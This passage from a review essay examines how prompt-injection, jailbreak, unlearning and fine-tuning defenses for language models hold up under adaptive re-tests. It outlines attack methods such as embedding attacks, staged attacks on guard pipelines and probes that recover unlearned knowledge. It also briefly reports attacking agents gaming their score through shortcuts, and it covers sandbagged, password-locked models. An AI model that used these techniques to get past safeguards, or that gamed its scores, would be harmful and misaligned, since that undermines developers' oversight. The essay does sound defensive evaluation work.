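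#### Limits of the study

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures may not be comparable across defenses, because they followed each defense's original test procedure and the procedures differ. They say they aimed to show that current evaluations "fall short and yield misleading results", not to evaluate each defense fully. The study supports that claim well, but it is much weaker evidence about what share of all defenses would fail.

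Nasr and colleagues left out defenses such as CaMeL, which set the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Injected text can't change that plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The team also says these defenses suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce how useful the agent is. Those are fair reasons to leave them out of a study about misleading tests, but the twelve tested defenses therefore leave out some of those most likely to withstand attack. Five members of the team had also helped design CaMeL.

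The attacking team included people who had written about some of the twelve defenses. Chawin Sitawarin, one of the study's lead authors, had co-written the StruQ paper, and Sander Schulhoff had written the guide that the study cites for Prompt Sandwiching. This makes it harder to argue that the team misunderstood those two defenses.

### A cheaper attacker, and defenses that mostly held

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses, including CaMeL and three others that limit what an agent can do. Its attacker is much weaker than the one in the twelve-defense study. It doesn't know which defense is in place and learns only whether an injection worked. A language model revises the injection six times, and the same text has to work on agents handling different requests.

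Even this attacker got past several defenses that had looked strong. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% under the static attack to 28.0% under the adaptive one. It rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, which removes suspicious text, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. All three still stopped some attacks, since the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defense.

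These rates are far below the 71% for PIGuard and 90% for Protect AI in the twelve-defense study. The agents ran on different models, and the attacker in that study had hundreds of queries, saw the detector's score and could tailor its text to a single request. A detector reported to "fail under adaptive attack" can therefore still stop most attempts by an attacker who makes less effort.

Two of PIGuard's four authors, Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, also co-wrote *AutoDojo*, whose results suggest that PIGuard's perfect static score was misleading.

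The defenses that limit an agent's actions did better. Progent restricts which tools the agent can use, according to what the user asked for. CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from, so that untrusted text can't trigger a consequential action. None relies on recognizing an attack, so rewording the injection does little to help the attacker. The adaptive attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defense overall.

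*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that Progent held up. On an open-weight model, the attack success rate was 4.2% before the attacks were adapted and 2.6% after. The test was small, so the decrease means little, but there was no sign of the jump seen with other defenses.

DRIFT also limits the agent's actions, but it relies partly on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. The adaptive attack more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT on every model tested, though on GPT-4o-mini the rate rose only from 2.6% to 6.4%. This suggests that the language model is the weaker part of such a defense.

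On four of the five models, CaMeL reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defense did. DRIFT lowered the completion rate by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7. ROPE looks like the best compromise between protection and task completion in these results, but four of its five authors also worked on *AutoDojo*, so an independent test would be more convincing.

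How users word their requests also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues compared requests that specify everything, such as changing an address to one the user gives, with requests that let outside text determine the action, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. With the PIGuard filter in place, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time on fully specified requests and 54.2% of the time on open-ended ones. When an agent is supposed to take its tasks from a document, an injected task may not look like an attack. A single benchmark average hides this difference, and a benchmark with mostly fully specified requests will make a filter look better than it is.

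### Re-tests by AI agents

*AutoDojo* did not need a person to design each attack, which is some evidence against the 2020 view that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Other researchers have tested that view more directly.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the descriptions and code of defenses for image classifiers and asked the agents to write working attacks. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defenses written as teaching exercises but only 37% of the real ones. The exercises implement ideas from the literature in clean, simple code, so much of the gap comes from the difficulty of working with messy research code.

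Carlini and colleagues chose the real defenses in a way that is closer to the medical method than anything in the language model studies. They started with 612,495 papers from the preprint server arXiv and used automated filters to cut these to 1,652 that might propose a defense against adversarial examples. From these, they picked by hand 211 distinct defenses with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, often because it depended on outdated software, and were left with 51 implementations from 46 papers. A systematic re-test of language model defenses may face the same losses, and it is hard to say whether the defenses that still run are better or worse than the rest.

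The 37% depends on the agents' skill as much as on the strength of the defenses. A real defense may have survived only because its code was confusing. Carlini and colleagues also caution that a successful attack is not a definitive break, because they may have run a simplified or badly tuned version of the defense. The agents were also improving fast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the real defenses and the later Claude Opus 4 broke 30%, though the two did almost equally well on the exercises. Both models are now well behind the best available.

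*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that wrote new attack algorithms instead of individual attacks. The agents started with a library of more than 30 published algorithms. They then wrote variations, tested them and built on the results, with a fixed computing budget for each attack. The researchers ran the resulting algorithms on two targets:

- **GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B**, an open-weight guard classifier from OpenAI. On 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen, the best new algorithm succeeded 80% of the time. The best published one managed 48%.
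- **Meta SecAlign**, in its 70-billion-parameter version. The new algorithms succeeded in all 50 test cases, against 82% for the best published algorithm after automated tuning. The agents had developed them on other models and for a different task.

The Meta SecAlign result adds little to the case against that defense, which the twelve-defense study had already broken. It matters more as evidence that attacks now take less expert labor, since the agents did work that used to take specialists. In both cases the attacker needed the model's weights. In the Meta SecAlign test, the attack also only had to make the model produce a single harmless word, which is easier than making an agent carry out a series of actions.

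Most of the improvement came from recombining human-designed algorithms, and agents that started with only one of them did much worse. One agent ran out of real improvements and began to game the score, for example by searching for lucky random starting points. The researchers had to tell another to stop using a shortcut that solved the test without producing a better attack. They still propose that any new defense should at least have to survive attacks like these. That seems reasonable for a defense claimed to withstand an attacker who has the model's weights, but it would be a poor test of one that only limits what an agent can do.

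#### Adaptation or just more attempts?

Since adaptive tests also allow more attempts, it is fair to ask whether adaptation itself does much. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested this separately. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds and sees each response before it tries again. It tests models rather than published defenses. In the first round, attacks succeeded between 0% and 1% of the time, depending on the defending model. By the fifteenth round the range was 7.9% to 16.8%. (In the abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, Jain and colleagues had given 8.3% to 19.0%.)

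They then repeated three scenarios with the same limit of 15 attempts, but hid the earlier attempts and responses from some attackers. Attackers who could see this history won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. At least in these scenarios, the attackers' success depended on learning from the responses.

The same study helps explain why tests using collections of old attacks make models look safer than they are. Jain and colleagues saved the messages from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The messages worked again 67% of the time on the model they had originally beaten, but only 12% of the time on other models. Most attacks that worked against an older model will therefore probably fail against a new one, whether or not the new model is safer.

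They also tried a simple defense on six scenarios, a paragraph telling the model to trust its original task over later text that contradicts it. The average attack success rate fell from 41% to 26%. The rate fell to zero in two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, but did not change in one where the attacker tried to extract a password. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether the paragraph would help with a particular job.

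#### Agent swarms in late 2026

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that static attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By the fall of 2026, attacks saved from a large public competition of human attackers succeeded less than 1% of the time on Google's recent Gemini models. This low rate is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because people had developed those attacks against other models and did not get to adapt them.

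Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built an attacker from 16 AI agents that work in pairs, share notes and can see one another's best attempts. Together the agents get up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. In each scenario, they try to make the model take an action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording health data when the user asked to book a tutor. The actions are mostly harmless in themselves. This separates a model's ability to ignore planted instructions from its ability to recognize a dangerous request, but it probably also makes the attacks easier.

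The swarm, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, succeeded in 99 of the 100 scenarios against each of three leading open-weight models. It succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon itself in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 with the full budget. The team switched off the separate filters that normally protect Gemini, so these results apply to the models alone, not to Google's products.

In a smaller test with those filters on, a swarm with a weaker attacking model succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, using at most 25 tries each. A publicly available adaptive attack succeeded in 2. The scenarios, attacker and budget all differ from those in the main experiment, so the low success counts don't measure how much the filters helped.

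These results largely refute the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, at least for prompt injection. Tramèr and colleagues were right that no fixed attack beats every defense, but an AI agent can now do much of the tuning that they thought needed a person. People may still find attacks that agents miss. Jain and colleagues point out that an attacking model can refuse to try some strategies that a human attacker would try.

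The results of automated tests also depend heavily on which model attacks. When Kurakin and colleagues used any of three older Gemini models as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 tries in all 100 scenarios. A developer with access only to those older models could have run a careful adaptive test and reported an attack success rate of zero.

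## Single jailbreak defenses followed from claim to re-test

Researchers who re-test a single defense usually explain what its developers measured, what they changed in the re-test, and how much each change mattered. A study of twelve defenses has little room for that detail.

### Circuit Breakers

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. If a jailbreak gets past the refusal, the model can still produce the harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the answer itself.

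As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called its internal state. Zou and colleagues trained a copy of the model on two sets of text and compared its internal states with the original's:

- On harmful answers, the training penalty is max(0, cos(h, h′)), where h is the original model's state and h′ is the copy's. The penalty reaches zero once the two states are at right angles, so the copy can no longer use the states that led to the harmful answer.
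- On harmless conversations and refusals, the penalty is the distance between h and h′, which keeps the copy's normal behavior intact.

Training starts with all the weight on the first penalty and ends with equal weight on both. If the trained model begins a harmful answer, it typically drifts into gibberish or a refusal.

The developers tested the method on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, using nine attacks that the model had not seen in training. On Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and scores on general ability tests fell by less than 1%. On Cygnet, a version with further modifications, the success rate was 0% for every attack but one.

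#### The attack on embeddings

That one was an embedding attack. A language model first turns text into numbers, called an embedding, and this attack changes those numbers directly, so it can use inputs that nobody could type. In the original test, it succeeded 9.6% of the time on the Llama model and 15.7% on a Mistral model.

About a month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected the attack had been too weak. In image classification, an attacker who can change the input without limit should always succeed, so a success rate near 10% is a warning sign. They changed the attack's optimization method and starting point without adding computation, and the success rate rose to 51.7% on Llama and 57.2% on Mistral. When they also checked 20 responses collected during each attack, it reached 100% on both models.

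The last step gives the attacker more chances per request, which accounts for part of the final jump. The first two changes don't, and their results already contradict the original figures. The revised attack also succeeded 100% of the time on three ordinary models without circuit breakers, but Zou and colleagues had started from different models, so this isn't quite the with-and-without comparison needed to show a reversal.

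It is debatable whether an embedding attack is part of the original threat model. Zou and colleagues called it "unrealistically strong", and Schwinn and Geisler agree that it is unrealistic for proprietary models, whose users can only send text. But Zou and colleagues presented their embedding results as a stand-in for the worst case, and they released the models, so anyone could run the attack. It seems fair to count the 100% result as a break of the worst-case claim, though it doesn't contradict the claim about ordinary prompts.

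*Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024) challenged that claim too. Thompson and Sklar posted it on July 15, a few days after the release of the code and models, and reported that text prompts designed using the model's internal states also broke the defense easily. Designing those prompts requires the weights, but so did one of the text attacks in the original test. Nasr and colleagues later reached a 100% attack success rate as well.

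Thompson and Sklar also found that the defense raised the refusal rate from 4% to 38.5% on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The original tests by Zou and colleagues had mostly missed this problem, measuring a rise from 2.2% to 6.2% on real user conversations. In the comments on *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one of the post's authors repeated that measurement and got similar numbers, so both results are probably right for their own kind of prompt. The same author found that the model refused to help someone who had Covid and could barely breathe, because the request included the words "without breaking the law". Some of the measured safety may therefore come from the model refusing anything that sounds suspicious.

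#### Human testers in conversation

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested Circuit Breakers and three other defenses about two months after the Circuit Breakers paper. They hired people experienced in attacking models and gave them an ordinary chat window. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, for at most 30 minutes per person. An answer counted as harmful only if human reviewers and then a language model classified it that way.

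Two of the other defenses also retrain the model. LAT trains it to stay safe while an attacker disturbs its internal states, and DeRTa trains it to refuse even after it has started answering. In the automated column below, a defense failed on a request if any of six automated attacks succeeded.

| Defense | Automated attacks | Human testers | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
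| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 0% (developers' figure) | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

On the three defenses that the team tested against both human and automated attacks, people succeeded 19 to 65 percentage points more often than the six automated attacks combined. The team removed sensitive material and released 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts. Some of these conversations were with a model that had undergone unlearning.

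The original evaluations gave the attacker only one message, but about 92% of the humans' successful HarmBench attacks took more than one. Zou and colleagues had limited their conclusion to single-turn conversations, so most of the human successes don't strictly contradict it. That limit makes the claim much less useful to anyone running a chatbot, since users can send more than one message.

Automated tests were also a poor guide to which defense was stronger. Cygnet did better than plain Circuit Breakers in automated tests, but the human testers broke Cygnet more often than Circuit Breakers. Li and colleagues warn against comparing Cygnet's two figures directly, because the developers may have used different system instructions.

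The human figures don't establish a reversal for any of the four defenses, because the testers did not attack an undefended Llama 3 under the same rules. If they had broken it on, say, 95% of requests, Circuit Breakers would have stopped nearly half of those successes. One tester thought LAT was only marginally harder to break than normal Llama 3, but was going from memory.

The developers of Circuit Breakers helped Schwinn and Geisler with their evaluation. Gray Swan, the company that developed Cygnet, gave Li and colleagues permission to attack it. Li and colleagues sent their results to the developers of the defenses before publishing.

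### JBShield

JBShield, which appeared in early 2025, uses a model's internal states to detect jailbreaks. Derya and Sunar re-tested it in May 2026 in *Revisiting JBShield*.

JBShield gives each prompt two scores. The toxic score measures how far the prompt moves the model's internal state in the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The jailbreak score does the same for the direction that separates jailbreak prompts from plain harmful ones. JBShield flags a prompt only when each score meets or exceeds its threshold. A second component then adjusts the internal states to push the model toward a safe answer.

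The developers had reported 0% attack success on Llama-3-8B in an adaptive test, in which the attacker tried to weaken the toxic signal and strengthen the jailbreak signal. But they did not describe the attack in detail or release its code, so Derya and Sunar could not repeat it and designed their own.

The first attack on JBShield suppressed the model's tendency to refuse but ignored the detector, and it succeeded at most 6.1% of the time. An attack aimed only at the detector reached 50%. Combining the two goals raised the best result to 53.4%, with an average of 46.2% over five settings. In the combined attack, the toxic score nearly always fell below its threshold, while the jailbreak score always stayed above its own. JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are above their thresholds, so an attacker has to defeat only one check. With the second component switched on, the attack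 still succeeded up to 30.7% of the time.

The attack produced 88 candidate prompts from 100 requests, and 47 of them succeeded. That is 53.4% of candidates but 47% of requests. The attacker needed the model's weights and full knowledge of the detector. This still counts as a break, because the developers' own adaptive test also assumed an attacker who could optimize against the detector. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples didn't fix the problem.

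#### The proposed repair

Derya and Sunar propose a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the model's internal state aligns with its "refusal direction" at three layers for each of the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives 15 numbers. RTV then calculates how far these numbers are from the typical patterns for harmless prompts and for plain harmful prompts, allowing for how the numbers normally vary together. It flags a prompt that is far from both patterns. A plain harmful request can pass, since the model should refuse it anyway.

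RTV caught all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had developed against JBShield, at a setting meant to flag 5% of normal prompts. Those prompts weren't designed to evade RTV, so this was the easier test. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works and succeeded 7% of the time, using about 13 times as many optimization steps.

RTV was worse than JBShield on some older attacks. It caught 58% of the prompts from one automated rewriting attack, while JBShield caught 77%. On another attack, RTV caught 72% and JBShield caught 97%. JBShield needs examples of each attack type in advance, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

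The evidence for RTV appears to come only from its designers, on a single model. The evidence for JBShield was similarly limited when its developers reported 0%. Derya and Sunar also left embedding attacks for future work, although other researchers have used such attacks to beat detectors that rely on similar statistics. An outside test would be more informative than another by the same team.

### Guard classifiers in sequence

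*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that no major developer is publicly known to have adopted Circuit Breakers or similar training. Successful attacks on Circuit Breakers therefore can't be called reversals. Companies rely more on layers of guard classifiers, typically one that screens the request and another that screens the answer.

In work presented at AAAI 2026, McKenzie and colleagues built a pipeline of guard models to screen requests to the open-weight model Qwen3-14B and its answers. The best guard they found was an ordinary 9-billion-parameter model prompted with instructions and a few examples. It did better than ShieldGemma, a version of the same model trained specifically as a guard. When the prompted model screened both requests and answers, none of three static attacks succeeded on a set of unambiguously dangerous requests. The conditions favored the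 defender because the team had set all the guards to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most products could tolerate.

They then attacked the components one at a time and combined the results. This staged attack succeeded on 71% of the requests. It used 40 rewordings of each request, as did the strongest static attack, so extra tries per request don't explain the difference. But preparing the staged attack took 507 hours of computing on a high-end processor, and the 71% came from the best of four versions.

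The earlier tests had missed the problem because they reused attacks designed for models without guards. The pipeline also revealed which component had blocked each attempt, and the staged attack used this information to target that component alone.

McKenzie and colleagues also developed attacks on a different pipeline and tried them on their own pipeline. These attacks succeeded on 33% of requests and took only 15 hours of computing. The abstract presents this as evidence that an attacker needs no access to the target pipeline. That is slightly too strong, because the team saved time by picking the best attacks based on checks against the target's individual components.

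Developers can make staged attacks harder by giving identical refusals and running every check even after one has flagged the request, so that attackers learn nothing from the response time. A guard that reads the answer while the model is still writing it would have stopped the transferred attack. The team found similar weaknesses in two commercial models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

*STACK* suggests that a 0% success rate for static attacks is weak evidence of security, even for layered guards. It does not record a break of anyone else's published claim, because the same people built and broke the pipeline in one paper.

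#### Which combinations help

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, September 2026) compared combinations of defenses. Luo and Han started with 19 attacks and 15 defenses, kept five representative attacks, and measured each setup's relative reduction in attack success rate, so a fall from 80% to 20% is a 75% reduction. They ran this comparison on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and measured the loss of answer quality on three newer ones.

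Single defenses reduced attack success by 2% to 80%. Guard classifiers generally did much better than changes to the prompt. RPO, one of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, reduced attack success by only 2.2%, even against attacks that weren't adapted to it. It also lowered answer quality by 16.3%, so an operator would have good reason to drop it.

Luo and Han recommend three combinations for different needs:

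| Combination | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Two input guards, a change to the prompt and three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds |

Adding guards helped, but usually by less than it would have if their misses were unrelated. The two small input guards, PromptGuard and WildGuard, reduced attack success by 54.0% and 79.9% on their own. Together they let through 13% of the attacks that had worked before, compared with about 9% expected from unrelated misses. This check is rough because the figures are averages over several attacks and two models, but other pairs in the study show the same pattern.

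The combinations also worked on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with reductions of 85% to 100%. The two larger combinations wrongly rejected 7% to 8% of harmless prompts chosen to sound risky, while the smallest rejected 1.2%.

None of these attacks targeted the guards. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on undefended models, arguing that attacks tailored to particular defenses could look cherry-picked. This choice is reasonable for ranking defenses against ordinary attackers. But McKenzie and colleagues' pipeline had also looked excellent under static attacks, so the 97.4% doesn't show protection against someone who studies the pipeline first.

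### From single cases to a break rate

The JBShield re-test shows how easily a result can go unrecorded when a defense survives an attack. Derya and Sunar's first attack had a success rate of 6.1% or less. If they had stopped there, they would have had modest evidence that JBShield works, but probably not a paper. Nobody knows how many other teams tried to break a defense, failed and moved on.

Researchers also pick targets that look breakable. Schwinn and Geisler, for example, chose a result that seemed too good given the history of defenses for image classifiers. The time from claim to break is also a poor measure of a defense's strength. Circuit Breakers lasted about a month and JBShield more than a year, but the difference may only reflect how soon someone with the right skills took an interest.

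One of Thompson and Sklar's findings rested on a single example, and a commenter objected that they had tuned the attack on the same example they used to test it. Another commenter replied that one failure is informative when the claim is about the worst case. Both have a point, because one successful attack disproves a claim that attacks never work but shows little about how much harder the defense makes them.

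The clearest outside confirmations so far are for prompt injection defenses that limit what an agent can do, such as Progent. Among jailbreak defenses, Circuit Breakers has a partial confirmation, on a different task. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes attempts to recover abilities that a model shows only when given a password. One technique recovered 99% of the hidden performance from an ordinary password-locked model. After the researchers added circuit breaking, it recovered none, and further training recovered at most 19%. On a similar model released by another team, the technique recovered 97% of the raw performance, but the model's text became much less coherent.

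## Experiments on unlearning and fine-tuning resistance

Developers usually judge unlearning by the model's answers, which can be misleading, as they can with a password-locked model. A model that gets questions about dangerous viruses wrong may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it but no longer use it.

According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), unlearned knowledge should ideally stay inaccessible under attacks meant to extract it, in unfamiliar situations such as a foreign language, and after a small amount of fine-tuning.

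*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a stricter definition, using the example of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning had removed the answer, the model's weights would come out the same, apart from chance, whichever year was correct. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps in guessing another. Calculating this for a large model is impractical, so researchers try to recover the knowledge instead. Success shows that the knowledge was still there, but failure doesn't prove it is gone, because a different method might have recovered it.

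### How the main methods work

Developers usually start with two collections of text. The forget set covers what they want to remove, such as papers on making viruses more dangerous, and the retain set covers what they want to keep, such as general biology.

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the training text. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set. Because that alone would damage the model's other abilities, developers usually add ordinary training on the retain set. The combined method, gradient difference, minimizes −L_forget + αL_retain, where α sets the weight given to keeping other abilities. The forget loss has no upper limit, so if α is too small, training can keep raising it until the model writes nonsense.

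Negative preference optimization (NPO) limits this. It adapts a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it uses only the rejected ones. For each forget-set answer, the loss is (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where r is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original model, and β is a constant. As r approaches zero, the loss levels off and training stops lowering the answer's probability.

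Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal states at a chosen layer by penalizing ‖h′ − cu‖² on the forget set and α‖h′ − h‖² on the retain set. Here h is the original model's state, h′ is the new model's state, u is a fixed random direction, c scales it, and α is a weight. On hazardous topics, the later layers therefore receive something close to noise. Circuit Breakers is similar but has no random target.

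RMU's developers introduced it together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which RMU cut a model's score on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Judged by its answers alone, the model appeared to have lost nearly all of the hazardous knowledge covered by the biology questions.

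### Retraining on some facts, testing on others

Testers can look for hidden knowledge in an unlearned model by fine-tuning it on the removed facts, but if its score recovers, the model may have learned the facts again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by using facts that don't help in guessing one another. They try to remove all the facts from the model, retrain it on four-fifths of them, and test it on the rest. If the score on the remaining fifth recovers, the model must have kept those facts.

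Deeb and Roger ran this test mainly on Llama 3 8B with four kinds of facts: the years of 20th-century events, exam questions from separate subjects, WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed, and birthdays of invented people. The model had learned many of the answers in the first three sets during pretraining, its original training on a large body of text, but they had to fine-tune it on the birthdays. They then applied RMU, gradient difference or training on wrong answers, at a strength that lowered the model's score on knowledge it was supposed to keep by no more than 5%.

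The recovery rate is the unlearned model's score after retraining, divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, it was at least 88% with every method, so most of the knowledge was still in the weights. The rate slightly overstates recovery because the scores include lucky guesses, but correcting for them doesn't change that conclusion. If the original model had scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. Subtracting 25 points for guessing from both scores would lower the rate to 79%.

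The results for birthdays were different. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%. As a check, Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate under 35% is about what a model that had never learned them would reach. These two methods may therefore really have removed facts that the model had learned shortly before. Tests in which researchers teach a model fictional facts and then unlearn them may thus be a poor guide to how well a method removes knowledge from pretraining, which is what developers mostly want to remove. However, Deeb and Roger tried only one such set of facts.

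They also tested whether retraining can recover knowledge that a model certainly still has. They taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of them. The score on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other hidden birthdays quickly raised it to 83%. Retraining could still miss facts that are hidden in many separate places, so a low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. The method works only for independent facts. It can't test whether a model has unlearned a skill such as programming, because training on one part of a skill improves the rest.

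### How little it takes to undo unlearning

Łucki and colleagues compared RMU and NPO with ordinary refusal training, which is not intended to remove knowledge. They applied each method separately to Zephyr-7B, and each lowered the model's biology score to between 28% and 30%. They then attacked each version in several ways. Most of these attacks either did not change the weights or used training data unrelated to the test, so they could not have taught the model the answers.

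| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing certain directions from internal states | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding an optimized prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting 1% to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

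The model scored 64.4% before any protection, so ten examples about other subjects undid nearly all of RMU's effect. With 1,000 such examples, all three versions recovered fully.

RMU did worse than refusal training under every attack in the table, which would point to a reversal for any developer who had adopted it. But RMU kept more of the model's general knowledge, at 57.1% against 49.7% for refusal training. NPO resisted every attack better than refusal training, but the model lost about six points of general knowledge. Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO, though some of its resistance may also come from the general damage to the model.

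These results do not all count equally against RMU. Its developers assumed an attacker without access to the weights, and they reported that fine-tuning on the forget set brings the knowledge back. The optimized prefixes count more against RMU, because its developers had reported that a standard automated attack of this type failed. Łucki and colleagues adapted that attack to RMU, and it worked. Deeb and Roger also point to the human testers in Li and colleagues' study, who used handwritten jailbreaks to get hazardous information out of an RMU model. That attack required only chat access, so it falls within the original threat model.

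### Reworded questions and hidden answers

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods against attackers who could only send prompts and see the outputs and their probabilities. The attacks reworded the WMDP biology questions as poems or conversations, translated them, removed technical terms, or put irrelevant text before them.

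One method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), failed. It had lowered Zephyr's score from 66.5% to about 30%, but irrelevant text in Hindi brought the score back to 57.3%. RMU, TAR (a defense designed to survive fine-tuning), and Circuit Breakers, which Jang and colleagues tested as an unlearning method, withstood every rewording.

These passes deserve some caution. TAR and three other methods that passed had also lost general ability, and a model that has become worse at everything will fail the hazardous questions too. RMU had kept its general ability, but only 40% of its answers to the hazardous questions were in a usable format, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues scored the unusable answers at 25%, the rate for guessing. Part of RMU's low score therefore comes from unusable answers, though the questions it answered in a usable format may have been the easier ones.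 The test also used a fixed list of rewordings that nobody adapted to RMU.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) looked for the answers inside the model. A language model's last step, the decoder, turns its final internal state into a score for every possible next word. They trained a new decoder for each layer on 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the other 20%. When asked in which year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the new decoder for a layer shortly before the end gave the correct answer, 2005.

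The same thing happened with gradient difference, NPO, a simplified version called SimNPO, and RMU. RMU had done well against earlier probes, which only chose among multiple-choice options. When the probe could write out an answer, RMU leaked more about hazardous biology than NPO or SimNPO did.

A model can store an answer that never reaches its output. The decoder computes word scores as WR + b, where R is the internal state. Suppose that for some direction v, Wv has the same value for every word. Moving R along v then adds the same amount to every score. Only differences between scores affect the choice of word, so anything stored along v has no effect on the output. This shows only that such hiding is possible, so the argument depends mainly on the probes. Their results would be more convincing if the same probes had also been run on a model that had never seen the material, because a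 probe trained on hundreds of similar questions may learn to guess well.

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose fixing this with PARS, which trains the model against such probes during unlearning. PARS looks better than its rivals on news articles, but by less than they say. They claim in their introduction that after a brief relearning attack, PARS reproduced 61% less of the original text than the best-known relearning-resistant method. The scores in their results table are 26.8 and 41.3, a reduction of 35%. On another benchmark, PARS and plain NPO had identical scores after relearning.

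The relearning attack retrains the model on part of the forget set and then tests it on the whole set, a flaw that Deeb and Roger avoided in their own design. After this attack, the SimNPO model scored 78.9 at reproducing the news articles, compared with 56.3 for the model before unlearning, so the retraining must have taught it some of the text.

### Defenses against malicious fine-tuning

Other developers try to make harmful retraining fail, without claiming that the knowledge is gone. Their threat model includes an attacker who has the weights and can therefore choose the training data, settings and duration. A defense normally counts as broken if ordinary changes to these defeat it.

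RepNoise, an early defense, trains a model so that its internal states on harmful text look like random noise at each layer. TAR (tamper attack resistance), another early defense, repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack of a set number of steps during training and adjusts the starting weights so that the attack achieves little.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested both in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Few Steps Further* that changing the random seed or the training program was enough to overturn the original conclusions. A random seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. An attacker has no reason to use the developers' seed and can easily try several. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, who helped lead the twelve-defense re-test, were also on Qi's team, so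 these two sets of breaks come from overlapping groups.

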